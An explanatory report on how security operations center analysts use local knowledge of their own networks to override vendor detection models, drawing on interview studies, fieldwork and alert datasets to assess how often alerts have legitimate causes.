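# Local environmental knowledge as grounds for overriding vendor detection models

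## How a security alert is made and what it means to override one

Most sizable organizations run software that monitors their computers and networks for signs of intrusion. When the software detects a possible sign, it sends an alert to the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors the organization's systems and decides how to respond. Some detectors are simple rules, while others are vendor models, which are machine-learning models that the product's supplier built mostly from data gathered outside the customer's network.

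Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) often override vendor detection products, meaning that they decide to act against the detector's verdict. For example, a detector flags a command as malicious, but the analyst remembers that the database team runs something like it every night and closes the alert. The override rests on local knowledge, which is what analysts know about their own organization's systems, people, schedules and business that the detector was not given. The analyst may well be right. But the explanation may also be a rationalization, which the analyst accepts because it is familiar or convenient and would keep whatever the available evidence showed, while an intruder goes unnoticed. The two can feel much the same to the analyst, so confidence can't be used to tell them apart.

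### The path of one alert

Suppose a Windows server in a mid-sized company starts PowerShell, the built-in scripting tool that administrators use to automate their work, at 2 a.m. The command line contains the option -EncodedCommand followed by several hundred letters and digits that are unreadable at a glance. The command may be running a backup job, or someone may be using it to steal the data that a backup job would copy.

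The letters and digits are Base64, a way of writing any data in ordinary characters. It is not encryption, and anyone can decode it in seconds. According to Microsoft's *about PowerShell exe*, the option is for submitting commands that need complex quotation marks, but attackers also use it to hide the words that simple filters search for. In its 2025 data, the security company Red Canary ranked PowerShell second among the attack techniques it tracks, with detections at 19.6% of its customers. However, Red Canary's *PowerShell* also warns that many platforms and administrators use encoded commands in their normal workflows, so alerting on every one would produce a lot of noise.

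The alert begins with a sensor on the server. IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes EDR as software that continuously collects data from laptops, servers and other devices, analyzes it in real time and can respond automatically. For the 2 a.m. event, it records that PowerShell started, along with the full command line, the account and the parent process (the program that launched PowerShell). Other sensors do the same for network traffic.

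Elastic's *Living off the Land Attack Detection* is a package built around ProblemChild, a vendor model that scores Windows events for "living off the land", the abuse of tools already present on a machine. Elastic trained the model on process records from various sources, which according to its *ProblemChild detecting living off the land attacks* include a collection of attack data from the software company Splunk, and Atomic Red Team, a library of small scripted attacks. For each event, the model returns a class, malicious or benign, and a probability. Fixed rules then turn this result into an alert. If the class is malicious and the probability is above 0.98, Elastic's *Machine Learning Detected a Suspicious Windows Event with a High Malicious Probability* assigns high severity and a risk score of 73. If the probability is 0.98 or below, Elastic's *Machine Learning Detected a Suspicious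 Windows Event with a Low Malicious Probability* assigns low severity and a risk score of 21. The share of alerts that are real attacks depends on how common attacks are on the monitored network, so a probability of 0.98 does not mean that 98 of every 100 such alerts are attacks.

The alert then usually travels to a security information and event management system (SIEM). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as a platform that collects, centralizes and analyzes log data from across a network. A well-configured one also compares that data with a baseline of normal activity. The SIEM can combine the PowerShell event with other records, such as a firewall log of a large transfer out of the building at 2:04.

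An analyst then reviews the alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which Tier 1 analysts make the first pass through the queue, Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats that raised no alert and do forensic work. Suppose the Tier 1 analyst decodes the string and finds commands that compress a database folder and copy it to another machine. Both a backup and someone preparing to steal data would do this. For alerts of this type, Palo Alto Networks' *PowerShell runs suspicious base64-encoded commands* recommends checking whether the program that launched PowerShell is malicious and what else the same PowerShell session did. These checks are sensible and the analyst can do them from the console, but they won't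 establish whether anyone at the company asked for the script.

An analyst can dismiss an alert or escalate it, but the software may already have acted. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint can investigate an alert automatically, label each piece of evidence "Malicious", "Suspicious" or "No threats found", and, depending on the customer's settings, quarantine a file or stop a process before anyone has read the alert. Overriding the verdict then means reversing that action, and if the verdict was wrong, the company may already have lost, for example, a night's backup. An analyst can also write an exception, which tells the software to ignore or allow the same thing in future. Because it applies to future activity, an exception is a much larger decision than closing one alert, even though many products let the analyst do either in a few clicks.

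### Four things an alert can turn out to be

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted alerts from a supercomputing center in Illinois into four categories by cause. The categories fit the PowerShell example well, but this report uses plainer names for three of them, with "true intrusion" for "true attack", "failed attack" for "attack attempt", and "false alarm" for "false positive".

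| Outcome | What it means | The 2 a.m. script |
|---|---|---|
| True intrusion | An attacker got in or did damage | An intruder ran the script and copied the database |
| Failed attack | An attacker tried and did not succeed | An intruder launched the script, but the account had no right to read the folder |
| Benign trigger | The alert correctly matched its condition, and the cause was legitimate | The command was encoded, as the rule required, and it was the backup |
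| False alarm | The condition was not present at all | A crude search for "-e" matched the harmless option -ExecutionPolicy |

Only two of the four cases involve an attacker, and a failed attack still deserves attention because whoever launched the script has an account on the server. An analyst who dismisses the alert is assuming that it is either a false alarm or a benign trigger. A false alarm is a fault in the detector, which the vendor can fix for every customer, whereas a benign trigger is not the detector's fault and can be settled by a fact about the company.

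Practitioners use "false positive" for both mistaken alerts and benign triggers, which are accurate alerts about legitimate activity, and sometimes for failed attacks as well. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) quote an engineer who says it depends on "how you perceive" the term, since a customer who already knows about an activity will call the alert a false positive even if it was accurate. Their interviewees attributed most of what they called false positives to benign triggers.

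Vendors do not use the term "false positive" consistently. In Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft tells customers to classify an accurate but unimportant alert as a true positive and then suppress it. Microsoft's wider portal has a separate label, "Informational, expected activity", for alerts that are technically accurate but represent normal behavior or simulated attacks. Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* add a "benign true positive" for its cloud-application product, which covers cases such as an authorized penetration test. For its email product, the same page lists only true and false positives, and defines false positives as confirmed non-malicious activity. The same authorized but odd-looking action could therefore count as a true positive in one Microsoft product and a false positive in another. A published false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of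 these conventions produced it.

The four categories come from work on rule-based alerts. A customized rule engine produced the alerts at the Illinois center. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, only two of whom used machine-learning tools. Applying the categories to vendor models takes some care, because a model's "condition" is less obvious than a rule's.

### "Malicious" and "unusual"

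An analyst can read a rule's condition. Despite its alarming title, Splunk's *Malicious PowerShell Process* searches only for the encoded-command option in its various spellings. If the backup job uses that option, the rule is working as written when it flags the job. Splunk lists legitimate scripts, administrators and applications as known sources of false positives and supplies an empty filter for the customer to fill in.

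Even alerts from rules can be hard to classify. A manager whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had a customer that sold what was apparently a folding table. Every sale of a "drop table" set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, though there was no attack. Whether that is a benign trigger or a false alarm depends on whether one takes the alert's condition to be the words or the attack.

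A classifier like ProblemChild labels an event "malicious". If the company approved the script that triggered the alert, that label is wrong, and an analyst who dismisses the alert is contradicting the model. An anomaly detector measures how far an event departs from what is normal for a machine or user, and labels it "unusual". On the first night of a new backup job, that label is correct. An analyst who dismisses the alert accepts that the event was unusual and explains why it happened.

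To override a "malicious" verdict, the analyst needs grounds for thinking that the model errs on events like this one, which is harder to argue if the model has a good record on such events. With an "unusual" verdict, the analyst has nothing to refute and needs to know how often unusual events on this network turn out to be hostile. The local fact also has to fit the verdict. "We wrote that script" is a reply to "malicious". If the analyst replies to "unusual" with "It runs every night", it is odd that tonight's run stood out. The detector may have too little history, or someone may have changed the script. An analyst who explains an anomaly as routine ought to find it more puzzling, at least until the logs show the earlier runs.

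Products often combine the two verdicts, that an event is malicious and that it is unusual, in one alert. ProblemChild first classifies events as malicious or benign. Elastic says it then uses anomaly detection to pick out the high-priority events in the malicious group. Palo Alto Networks gives its basic alert for encoded PowerShell low severity and describes the technique as one that attackers often use, without claiming that the particular command is malicious. Severity rises to medium for a rare command that arrives through a remote actor, and to high for a rare command launched by a scripting engine built into Windows. Before overriding such an alert, an analyst has to work out which of the two verdicts it reports.

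Microsoft uses customers' alert classifications to help train its product. An analyst who marks an alert as a false positive when it correctly identified unusual activity may therefore be feeding an error back into the product.

### What local knowledge consists of

Authorization is the most direct kind, where someone with the right to approve the activity did so. The Illinois center hires outside companies to attack its network as a test, and Yang and colleagues could set aside the resulting alerts because the center knew those companies' addresses. For the 2 a.m. script, the equivalent would be an approved change request that names the server and the job.

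Knowing who owns a system tells the analyst whom to ask about it, but organizations easily lose track of ownership. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the center's blocking system and never documented.

Knowledge of routine covers schedules, working hours and habits. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues learned to check where a customer was based after a SOC puzzled over a network that went quiet on Fridays. The analyst explained that people in Dubai might not keep the same working hours. Legacy constraints are old systems that an organization cannot easily replace and that keep triggering alerts about outdated Java or weak encryption for as long as they run. Business purpose is the broadest category. Analysts in the same study spent time investigating heavy traffic from a customer to another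 company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company.

More training data of the same kind would not give a model trained elsewhere these facts. A process record holds the program's name, command line and parent process, but not whether the head of infrastructure agreed to the activity. The facts also differ between customers. The same command line can be a backup at one company and a theft at another, so pooling data from both cannot settle which it is at a third. Vendors can add exceptions for whatever many customers share, as Elastic's low-probability rule does for commands that mention a particular temporary-file path, but these don't cover what is peculiar to each site. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, states in guidance written with partner agencies that every network is unique in its benign activity and files, and that vendor assurances are never enough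 to defend it.

The analyst may not have this knowledge either, because it is scattered across the organization. An analyst who closes an alert set off by a backup job, for example, may never have spoken to the person who wrote the job. CISA reports that defenders often work separately from the IT teams whose activity they are trying to interpret. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of network test messages that neither the SOC nor the networking team at the next desk could explain. It turned out that someone had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. Outside firms that monitor many customers have even less information, since a customer may refuse to share its network diagrams.

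Some local facts are true but of little use. Knowing that administrators use PowerShell barely helps an analyst tell a backup from data theft, because intruders who live off the land choose tools that administrators already use. CISA lists the belief that a legitimate administrative tool is safe to allow everywhere as a common misconception. At the other extreme, the Australian Signals Directorate notes that some activity is "always abnormal", and an outside provider can recognize it without knowing the customer. In-depth knowledge of the environment matters most for the subtler activity between these extremes.

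Some vendor products also learn from each customer, which somewhat blurs the line between vendor models and local knowledge. Palo Alto Networks lists a 30-day training period and a 14-day activation period for its encoded-PowerShell alert, which suggests a baseline drawn from the customer's own activity. With enough history, such a baseline could capture a routine like this server running an encoded script at 2 a.m. It cannot show whether the script was authorized, because it measures only repetition. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a significant risk that if an intruder is already inside while an organization is building its baseline, the malicious activity will pass for normal. It urges organizations to make extensive efforts during that period to check that activity that looks normal really is. If the thief's script had already been running every night when the 30 days began,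 the detector might not have flagged it.

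## What fieldwork and interviews show about analysts' knowledge of their networks

Researchers have studied analysts' local knowledge mainly by interviewing analysts, and in a few cases by working as analysts themselves. Their work describes well what analysts know about their networks and how they use that knowledge to dismiss alerts. It provides much less evidence on whether those dismissals were correct, because the researchers could seldom check. Most participants also worked with rule-based detectors, so their experience only partly applies to vendor models.

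### Knowing attacks and knowing the network

Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2004), in *I know my network*, carried out an early field study of intrusion detection, the work of watching a network for attacks. They distinguished common expertise, such as knowing how attackers break into web servers, which an analyst can take to any job, from situated expertise, which concerns one particular network. An analyst who knows that the machine named in an alert isn't a web server is using situated expertise, which is much the same as local knowledge. Their 2009 paper, *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection*, adds that nobody can fully specify situated expertise in advance, because the analyst's surroundings keep changing.

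Their fullest account, *Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (2009), draws on interviews with 11 people, two user-group meetings and a year of posts to a mailing list. They then surveyed 54 analysts to check their findings. All the interviewees knew at least one detection system, usually Snort, a free detector that matches network traffic against written patterns of known attacks. Most were network or system administrators who did security as one part of the job, so they had often set up the machines they were guarding.

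Marcus is a fictional analyst whose typical day combines events that participants described. In the morning, he dismisses two alerts, one for a web server attack on a machine that has no web server and one for a Windows attack on a Linux machine. His reasons are about the best local ones an analyst can have, because if the fact about the machine is true, the attack can't have worked, whoever launched it.

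Marcus then turns to an alert about the company's email server, which he helped set up. He remembers installing a firewall, but the attack came through a port that had to stay open for traveling staff, and nobody had applied the patch that would have stopped it. The server is now sending traffic over FTP, a file-transfer protocol, to a machine he has never seen. The company's firewall allows this because employees often need to download files from clients. Marcus knew the server well but still lacked the most important fact. If he had closed the alert because he remembered the firewall, his memory would have been accurate, but he would have dismissed a real attack.

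In the afternoon, Marcus looks at an alert about a file server and half remembers that its administrator patched something recently. He messages the administrator, who confirms that it was the right patch. Marcus then lowers the rule's severity but leaves the rule on because he still wants to know when it fires.

Analysts dismissed some alerts with less care. One participant said you could reassure yourself in two seconds that a familiar alert was another false positive. Participants kept nearly all their knowledge of their networks in memory. They rarely had records of what each server was for, and those records soon went out of date. Goodall and colleagues thought that relying on memory worked reasonably well on a small network but would become untenable as networks grew.

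Participants also used local knowledge to switch rules off. At one organization, analysts turned on every rule that came with Snort and received two and a half million alerts in a couple of hours. At another, an analyst removed the rules for Apache and PHP, which are common web software, because the organization ran neither. Removing those rules works only until someone installs either program. Analysts who cut back their rules knew they were probably missing real attacks.

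The analyst who removed the Apache rules also said that none of the alerts from the organization's two detectors had ever been a real attack, and that there had been no break-ins. An interviewer can't tell whether this is true, because an analyst who had been dismissing a quiet intruder's alerts would have the same impression. Another participant said that 90% of what the team saw was automated tools scanning the network for weaknesses, which Goodall and colleagues took as an estimate of easily recognizable false positives. Under the categories that Yang and colleagues used at the Illinois center, most of these scans would count as failed attacks. The analysts were probably right that the scans did no harm, but the scans were still hostile.

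### Researchers who worked as analysts

Analysts can't always say how they recognize normal activity, so interviews can miss some of what they know. The computer scientist Xinming Ou defines such tacit knowledge as knowledge that is difficult to explain or articulate. To study it, Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues trained three students in anthropological methods and placed them as working analysts in three SOCs, two at IT companies and one at a US public university. The students kept daily journals and reviewed them weekly with the research team. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (2014) covers about the first two months of the fieldwork.

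The first company's SOC had 22 analysts for around 350,000 devices, so nobody could know the machines the way Marcus knew his email server. If an alert took longer than three minutes, the analyst passed it to a colleague for a closer look. An analyst who judged an alert to be a false positive could hide everything involving that address or machine name for a few hours. The colleague could hide it for longer, and a Tier 2 analyst had to confirm a permanent suppression. Requiring more senior approval for longer exceptions makes sense, but even the shortest exception covered the whole machine, so it would also have hidden an intruder who reached that machine during those hours.

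Some dismissals involved no judgment. At the second company, software closed low-severity tickets that no analyst had taken after seven days. One of the three SOCs also counted how many tickets each analyst processed in a day, which rewards quick explanations over careful ones.

In one incident that a student worked on, local knowledge led the SOC to widen its investigation. A detector reported that a machine had downloaded a file that exploited a Java weakness. The analyst visited the file's source website and found an odd page with a single link, supposedly to a well-known program. The analyst downloaded the program and submitted it to malware-scanning sites, where most of the scanners flagged it. That would have been enough to open a case on one machine. However, the operations manager knew that in past incidents, when one machine in this kind of subnet (a section of the network) was compromised,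 the others usually were too, and told the analyst to check them all. Several turned out to be exchanging suspicious traffic. No vendor would have known the subnet's history. Local knowledge deserves more suspicion if it can only be used to close alerts.

New analysts at this SOC spent a few weeks watching experienced colleagues, then worked while those colleagues watched them. Sundaramurthy and colleagues argue that anyone, including a researcher, can acquire a SOC's tacit knowledge only through this kind of apprenticeship. This is plausible, though two months of journals can't establish it. But apprenticeship also passes on a habit of dismissing a certain alert in the same way as real knowledge of the network, and a newcomer would have trouble telling them apart.

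The fieldwork grew to four years in two academic and three corporate SOCs, according to *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity*, a presentation of the project. In a dissertation based on the fieldwork, Sundaramurthy describes capturing some of the analysts' tacit knowledge in a framework that detects phishing emails in near real time. At least some of what analysts find hard to explain can therefore be written down and then tested.

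The students worked beside analysts and recorded events as they happened, which avoids the problem of faulty memory. However, the fieldwork does not show which dismissals were mistakes, because the students closed alerts by the same procedures as everyone else, and Sundaramurthy and colleagues do not report reopening any to check what had caused them.

### What lay behind "99% false positives"

A lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms at one SOC were false positives, a figure they put in their paper's title. They first surveyed 20 practitioners to decide what to ask about, then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs for about an hour each.

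In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that knowing the state of the network was important for judging whether an alert was accurate, and nobody disagreed. Fifteen thought that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary. Eleven said they sometimes relied on experience and intuition, rather than alerts, to detect attacks. Practitioners' figures for how often alerts are real vary widely, from one in every 100 alerts investigated to one in four.

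Alahmadi and colleagues base their conclusion that most false positives were benign triggers largely on two interviewees. An incident responder in Bulgaria said so from experience, and a manager in the UK described "noisy" rules that did exactly what they should. Neither worked at the SOC that the 99% figure came from, and nobody in the study counted alarms by cause. The conclusion reasonably summarizes what experienced people believe, but testing it would require labeled alert records.

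Three of the cases that interviewees described show how much local reasons vary in quality. In one, the furniture seller's "drop table" orders set off the alarm for a database attack. The manager who described the case called the rule poor but said the SOC couldn't turn it off, presumably because someone might still attack the shop's database. The SOC therefore has to judge these alerts one at a time. It has good reason to expect false alarms because the customer sells tables, but a good reason to close a particular alert would be a matching order in the shop's sales records.

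The same manager complained of a flood of accurate alerts about outdated Java, which many companies still run. The reply "We know about that" is true, but the outdated Java still leaves the machines open to attack. An analyst who gets used to ignoring Java alerts from those machines could miss an attack that would succeed. In the incident that Sundaramurthy's student worked on, a Java alert was the first sign of the compromise.

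In the third case, the unannounced security tool flooded the network with test messages. The SOC investigated because it had no explanation ready. An analyst might naturally have guessed that the networking team was responsible and closed the alert. That guess would have been wrong, although the traffic was harmless, and the analyst would never have had a reason to doubt it.

All three stories end with a harmless cause, partly because analysts can only recount the outcomes they know about. An analyst who wrongly escalates an alert soon hears about it from whoever investigated it, but one who wrongly dismisses an alert hears nothing unless the intrusion is later discovered some other way. Analysts can therefore sincerely report that their knowledge serves them well even if it sometimes fails, and more interviews of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Alahmadi and colleagues also asked interviewees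 to talk through invented scenarios, such as a rise in traffic from a server to an outside address, but they did this to learn how analysts investigate and did not score the answers as right or wrong. They warn that interviewees may have misremembered events, and that they recruited the sample through their own contacts, mostly at security companies in Europe.

### In-house teams and outside providers

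Two of the seven SOCs were in-house teams, and the other five monitored other organizations' networks under contract. An in-house analyst can usually ask someone. The head of security at a British defense company described a SOC so small that an analyst could turn around and ask the manager, who sat three feet away. The manager may not know the answer either, for example who wrote a script that ran at 2 a.m.

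Outside providers see only the logs the contract covers, and they work from playbooks, written procedures that set out how to handle each kind of alarm and what each customer wants. One lead analyst at a provider said the more a customer shared, the better the SOC could do its job. Providers also have a different incentive. An engineer at another provider said most analysts were afraid of failing to report something, so they passed many alarms on to customers.

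A provider with little local knowledge tends to escalate too much. Often someone at the customer then overrides the alert by replying that they already know about the activity. That person may be well placed to know, or may be a busy administrator who has seen a dozen such messages that week. The interviewees all worked in SOCs, so the study offers little evidence about how customers make these decisions.

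Being an outsider can also help. The UK manager said that customers were sometimes unaware of changes on their own networks until the SOC asked why a server had gone quiet. An outside analyst who has no explanation has to ask, which makes the customer check something that an insider with a ready explanation might never have questioned.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), 13 of them in-house and five at outside providers. The most common complaint, made by 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was that they could not see enough of the network and its devices. One manager at an outside provider received alerts from devices that the provider had never agreed to monitor. Another had no full inventory of the customer's equipment.

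In-house teams also had gaps in their knowledge of the network. Administrators connected devices without reporting them, and employees plugged in their own routers to get something working. A participant at a university expected every student to bring at least four devices to class, so no list of machines could be complete. When there was an incident, the SOC there looked up who had logged in to the network from the affected machine. Login records are a sensible substitute for knowing the machines because they stay current without anyone having to remember them.

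Despite these complaints, 16 of the 18 rated their situational awareness as high, meaning roughly that they understood their environment and the threats to it well. The two who rated it as poor were managers who worked outside SOCs. Many participants must therefore have said both that they couldn't see the whole network and that they understood it well. Both can be true, but the combination is a reason not to take analysts' confidence in their local knowledge at face value.

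Kokulu and colleagues also report that 15 of the 18 did not consider false positives a major problem, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 99%. The difference may arise partly because people use the term differently, and partly because of tuning, since all the participants adjusted their detectors by hand when they came across a false positive. One manager offered to eliminate every false positive, which would mean missing some real attacks. A SOC with few false positives may therefore have good detectors, or it may have made so many exceptions that few alerts get through, and its analysts would describe both situations similarly.

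### What changes with machine-learning tools

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about machine-learning tools for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Fourteen had used or designed such a tool, whereas only two of Alahmadi's survey respondents used one. Seven of the 18 were managers, and only two were security analysts by job title. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the people who build, buy and manage these tools than about those who work through the alerts.

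Participants generally thought that machine-learning models were good at finding subtle patterns and bad at keeping false positives down. Too many false positives could get a product dropped, but participants tolerated missed attacks, partly because another tool might catch them. Customers mostly learn of false positives when someone looks at an alert and dismisses it, so the false-positive rate that gets a product dropped may include real intrusions that someone wrongly dismissed.

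Mink and colleagues define a false positive as a harmless event that the tool classified as malicious. Under this definition, the difference between a false alarm and a benign trigger largely disappears, because a model that labels an approved backup malicious is wrong. The claim that most false positives are benign triggers, which was made about rules, therefore can't be applied directly to classifiers. The practical point behind it, that a fact about the customer would often show whether an alert is harmless, may well apply to classifiers too.

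To use such a fact properly, an analyst needs some idea of why the model raised the alert. Knowing that backups are always encoded is relevant if the model flagged the backup script because the command was encoded, but not if it flagged the script because of the machine the data went to. One manager compared machine-learning alerts to a car's check-engine light, which shows only that something is wrong. Rules were not always clearer, but they had authors, and the same manager described having to track down whoever had written a rule to ask what it meant.

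Mink and colleagues described four kinds of explanation a tool could give for its verdict: the features that mattered most, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address. For each kind, at least 14 of the 18 participants thought it would help. Participants were giving opinions about examples, and nobody tested whether the explanations improved decisions. A developer said similar cases were most useful when they came from the customer's own environment, because cases from everywhere confused people. One engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false positive.

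Another engineer said that when a model flags something it had earlier let through, they would also investigate the earlier event, in case the model had missed an attack. That is a good habit, because an analyst might easily take the earlier event as proof that the activity is normal. The same engineer wanted the tool to show how colleagues had ranked similar alerts, and would give an alert less priority if 50 experienced analysts had done so. Such a display would spread shared mistakes as quickly as good local knowledge, and each analyst who followed the others would add to the apparent agreement.

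Participants said that customers could adapt a model by retraining it on local data, but that this took a lot of data and scarce staff who understood both security and machine learning. One manager spoke of needing 1,000 samples. A developer whose team had recorded normal activity for 30 days was still unsure whether that was the right amount. Rules are easier to adapt because an analyst can add a clause. If a model keeps flagging an unusual backup job, it is more practical to write an exception than to collect 1,000 examples of the job. The local knowledge is then kept outside the model, in a list that someone has to maintain.

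### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025), in *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, interviewed 12 analysts in five SOCs. They found that analysts cope with the volume of alerts by switching between careful attention and more or less automatic handling. If the alerts they handle automatically are the ones that look familiar, then analysts rely most on local knowledge when they think about it least.

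The most recent fieldwork concerns AI tools that help analysts search their data. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC. While they were there, the SOC's security vendor released an AI tool for writing database queries, which analysts use to look up the events around an alert. The tool had limited access to the company's own logs, and the analysts had no way to supply what was missing. It could only produce queries much like the examples in the vendor's online documentation.

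The researchers built an in-house alternative on top of a large language model. Its first version drew on examples from the vendor's website and one that the researchers had written, based on an investigation of an alert about repeated login failures. When the tool did not draw on that example, its queries were worse, and the analysts complained. The researchers then asked the analysts for examples from their own work. The analysts were busy and slow to provide them until the SOC's director told them to contribute. After that, they used the tool more and gave better feedback. But the researchers had also added a separate box for pasting in log data, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the examples. The tool also issued no verdicts that anyone could override. Still, like a vendor detection model, the vendor's AI lacked facts that only the customer had, and getting those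 facts from the analysts took time and a manager's instruction.

Another of the team's tools compared the vendor's list of computers with the company's own databases and found machines that had stopped reporting to the vendor's platform. The vendor's software could not raise alerts about activity on those machines.

Hahn and colleagues also wanted past investigations for a tool that would help analysts find the cause of an incident, but found few usable ones. Staff rarely wrote formal reports on causes, and typically did so for severe or escalated incidents. An alert that an analyst dismissed as harmless would not normally lead to a report, so the reports could not show how often such dismissals were right.

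## How often alert records show a legitimate local cause

Counting the causes of alerts takes alert records, because interviews can only show what analysts believe those causes are. In the most detailed count, Yang and colleagues traced at least 48.91% of a large set of alerts at the Illinois supercomputing center to benign triggers. Other records give shares from 17% to 71%, though the shares don't all measure the same thing. Most of the figures are also based on analysts' decisions about what was harmless, so they can't show how often those decisions were wrong.

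### Four years of alerts at one research center

The center's network monitoring tool, Zeek, raised 115,617,526 alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. Yang and colleagues classified the causes of only the 14.4 million alerts raised from December 2020 onward. By then the center had refined its rules and begun to block some suspicious traffic automatically.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
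| True intrusion | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unexplained | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The paper also gives the unexplained share as 23.77% in one place, but the counts work out to 23.72%. False alarms have no separate row and are included in the unexplained alerts, which may also include failed attacks, additional benign triggers and intrusions that the SOC missed.

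The evidence behind each row is different. The true intrusions come from the SOC's forensic reports, which analysts wrote after examining logs and copies of the affected machines. For failed attacks, the researchers started from the SOC's automatic blocking system, which acts only on patterns that the SOC considers highly reliable. The system had handled about 6.5 million of the alerts. The researchers compared these with what the SOC knew about its own network and found that about 2.5 million, or 39%, were benign triggers, including some from the SOC's hired testers. Even patterns trusted enough for automatic blocking can therefore match activity that local knowledge shows to be benign.

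To find the benign triggers, the researchers went through every type of alert with two of the SOC's analysts and wrote rules for recognizing legitimate causes. For some types, they listed addresses whose alerts the SOC could safely ignore. For others, they picked out likely benign triggers and asked users or administrators to confirm them. They counted an alert as a benign trigger only if the evidence was clear, so they call 48.91% a lower bound.

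| Benign trigger | Alerts | How the team recognized it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests by outside companies | 2,694,851 | Known addresses of the companies |
| Logging failures | 2,553,794 | Type of alert alone |
| Outside domain names hosted on the center's machines | 1,407,151 | Hand-made list of projects |
| Scheduled internal scans | 194,518 | Hand-made list of scanners |
| New addresses and machines | 138,633 | Type of alert, then confirmation by hand |
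| Other domain-name activity | 55,253 | List of projects, or a pattern of purely internal lookups |
| Weak or outdated encryption | 39,818 | Map of the center's legacy systems |
| Services with special permission | 260 | Analysts' list of exempt addresses |

Some alerts fall under more than one type, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total.

The domain-name alerts are the best example of using local knowledge. The rule flags an outside organization's domain name when it points to one of the center's machines, because this can mean an intruder has taken over the machine. But the center hosts websites for projects it runs jointly with other organizations. The network traffic doesn't show which projects the center agreed to host, so the team had to write that list by hand.

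The logging failures are different because an analyst can tell they aren't attacks without knowing anything about the center. Zeek was reporting a problem with its own records. Without the logging failures, benign triggers make up about 31% of all the alerts.

The outside tests were also unusual. About 92% of their alerts concerned Log4j, logging software in which a serious flaw became public in late 2021, and testers spent early 2022 checking for it. Together, the Log4j tests and the logging failures make up about seven in ten benign triggers. Excluding both from the count reduces benign triggers to about 22% of the remaining alerts. The 48.91% figure therefore accurately describes this center in these 20 months, but it is a poor guide to what another SOC should expect.

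Seven million alerts were too many to check individually, so the team mostly matched addresses and alert types. They counted any alert from a hired tester's address as benign, whatever the tester's machine was doing, and would have done the same for alerts from a listed scanner that an intruder had taken over. This method is reasonable for estimating a total, but a corroborated explanation for a single alert needs evidence about that event.

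### 384 addresses that were not on the list

Organizations scan their own networks to find weaknesses before attackers do, and the team had a list of the machines the center used for this. The list should have made alerts from internal scans among the easiest to explain, but another 384 internal addresses that weren't on it had also set off scanning alerts.

Yang and colleagues looked into the 384 addresses and found several legitimate causes. Some machines were running web crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. Others were running legitimate scanners that other units of the institution had set up without properly telling the SOC, or that SOC members had set up without properly documenting them. One of the poorly documented scanners was the test scanner that ranked as the center's most persistent "attacker". The researchers describe these findings as anecdotal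 and treated the 384 addresses as unexplained, which was right because a legitimate explanation for some machines doesn't show that the rest were harmless.

The two analysts knew the network about as well as anyone could, and they had much more time than an analyst working through a queue. They still couldn't immediately explain what hundreds of its machines were doing, and their colleagues had some of the information they were missing.

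An unfamiliar internal scanner does not always belong to another department, though an analyst might reasonably start to assume so after a few such discoveries. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, an attacker entered one of the center's servers through a database account that had no password, without setting off an alert. By 3:44, the server had downloaded three files and begun scanning. The first alert reported that an internal machine had contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds, which an undocumented scanner might also do.

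By 7:11 a.m., when an analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off, it had set off 1,100 alerts. Most were for attempts to log in to other organizations' web services, and a few were for password guessing. An average machine on the network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours. An analyst could have seen from these records that something was wrong without knowing whose server it was, because someone's scanner might have explained the first alert but not a thousand login attempts.

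### Counts from commercial products

The Illinois alerts came from rules on a single network, whereas Microsoft's detectors include both rules and machine-learning models. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, released GUIDE, a public dataset drawn from Microsoft's records. It has about a million incidents (groups of related alerts) from 6,100 organizations over two weeks. The customers' own analysts had graded the incidents as true positives, false positives or "benign positives", a label that roughly corresponds to benign triggers.

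GUIDE comes from one of Microsoft's geographic data regions. Of the graded incidents Microsoft used to train its own model in that region, 52% were benign positives, 34% were false positives and 14% were true positives. Across 12 regions, the averages were 46%, 35% and 19%, and the benign-positive share ranged from 28% to 70%.

An analyst's queue would show different shares, because Microsoft kept at most 1,000 incidents for each combination of detectors and grade. A detector with 50,000 dismissed incidents would count no more than one with 1,000. Customers also leave some kinds of incident ungraded. Freitas and Gharib add that "benign positive" has no standard definition and that analysts apply it inconsistently, even within one SOC. The finding that customers judged most graded incidents harmless is therefore more reliable than the exact split between benign and false positives. The shares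 also combine rules with machine-learning models, so they don't give a rate for vendor models alone.

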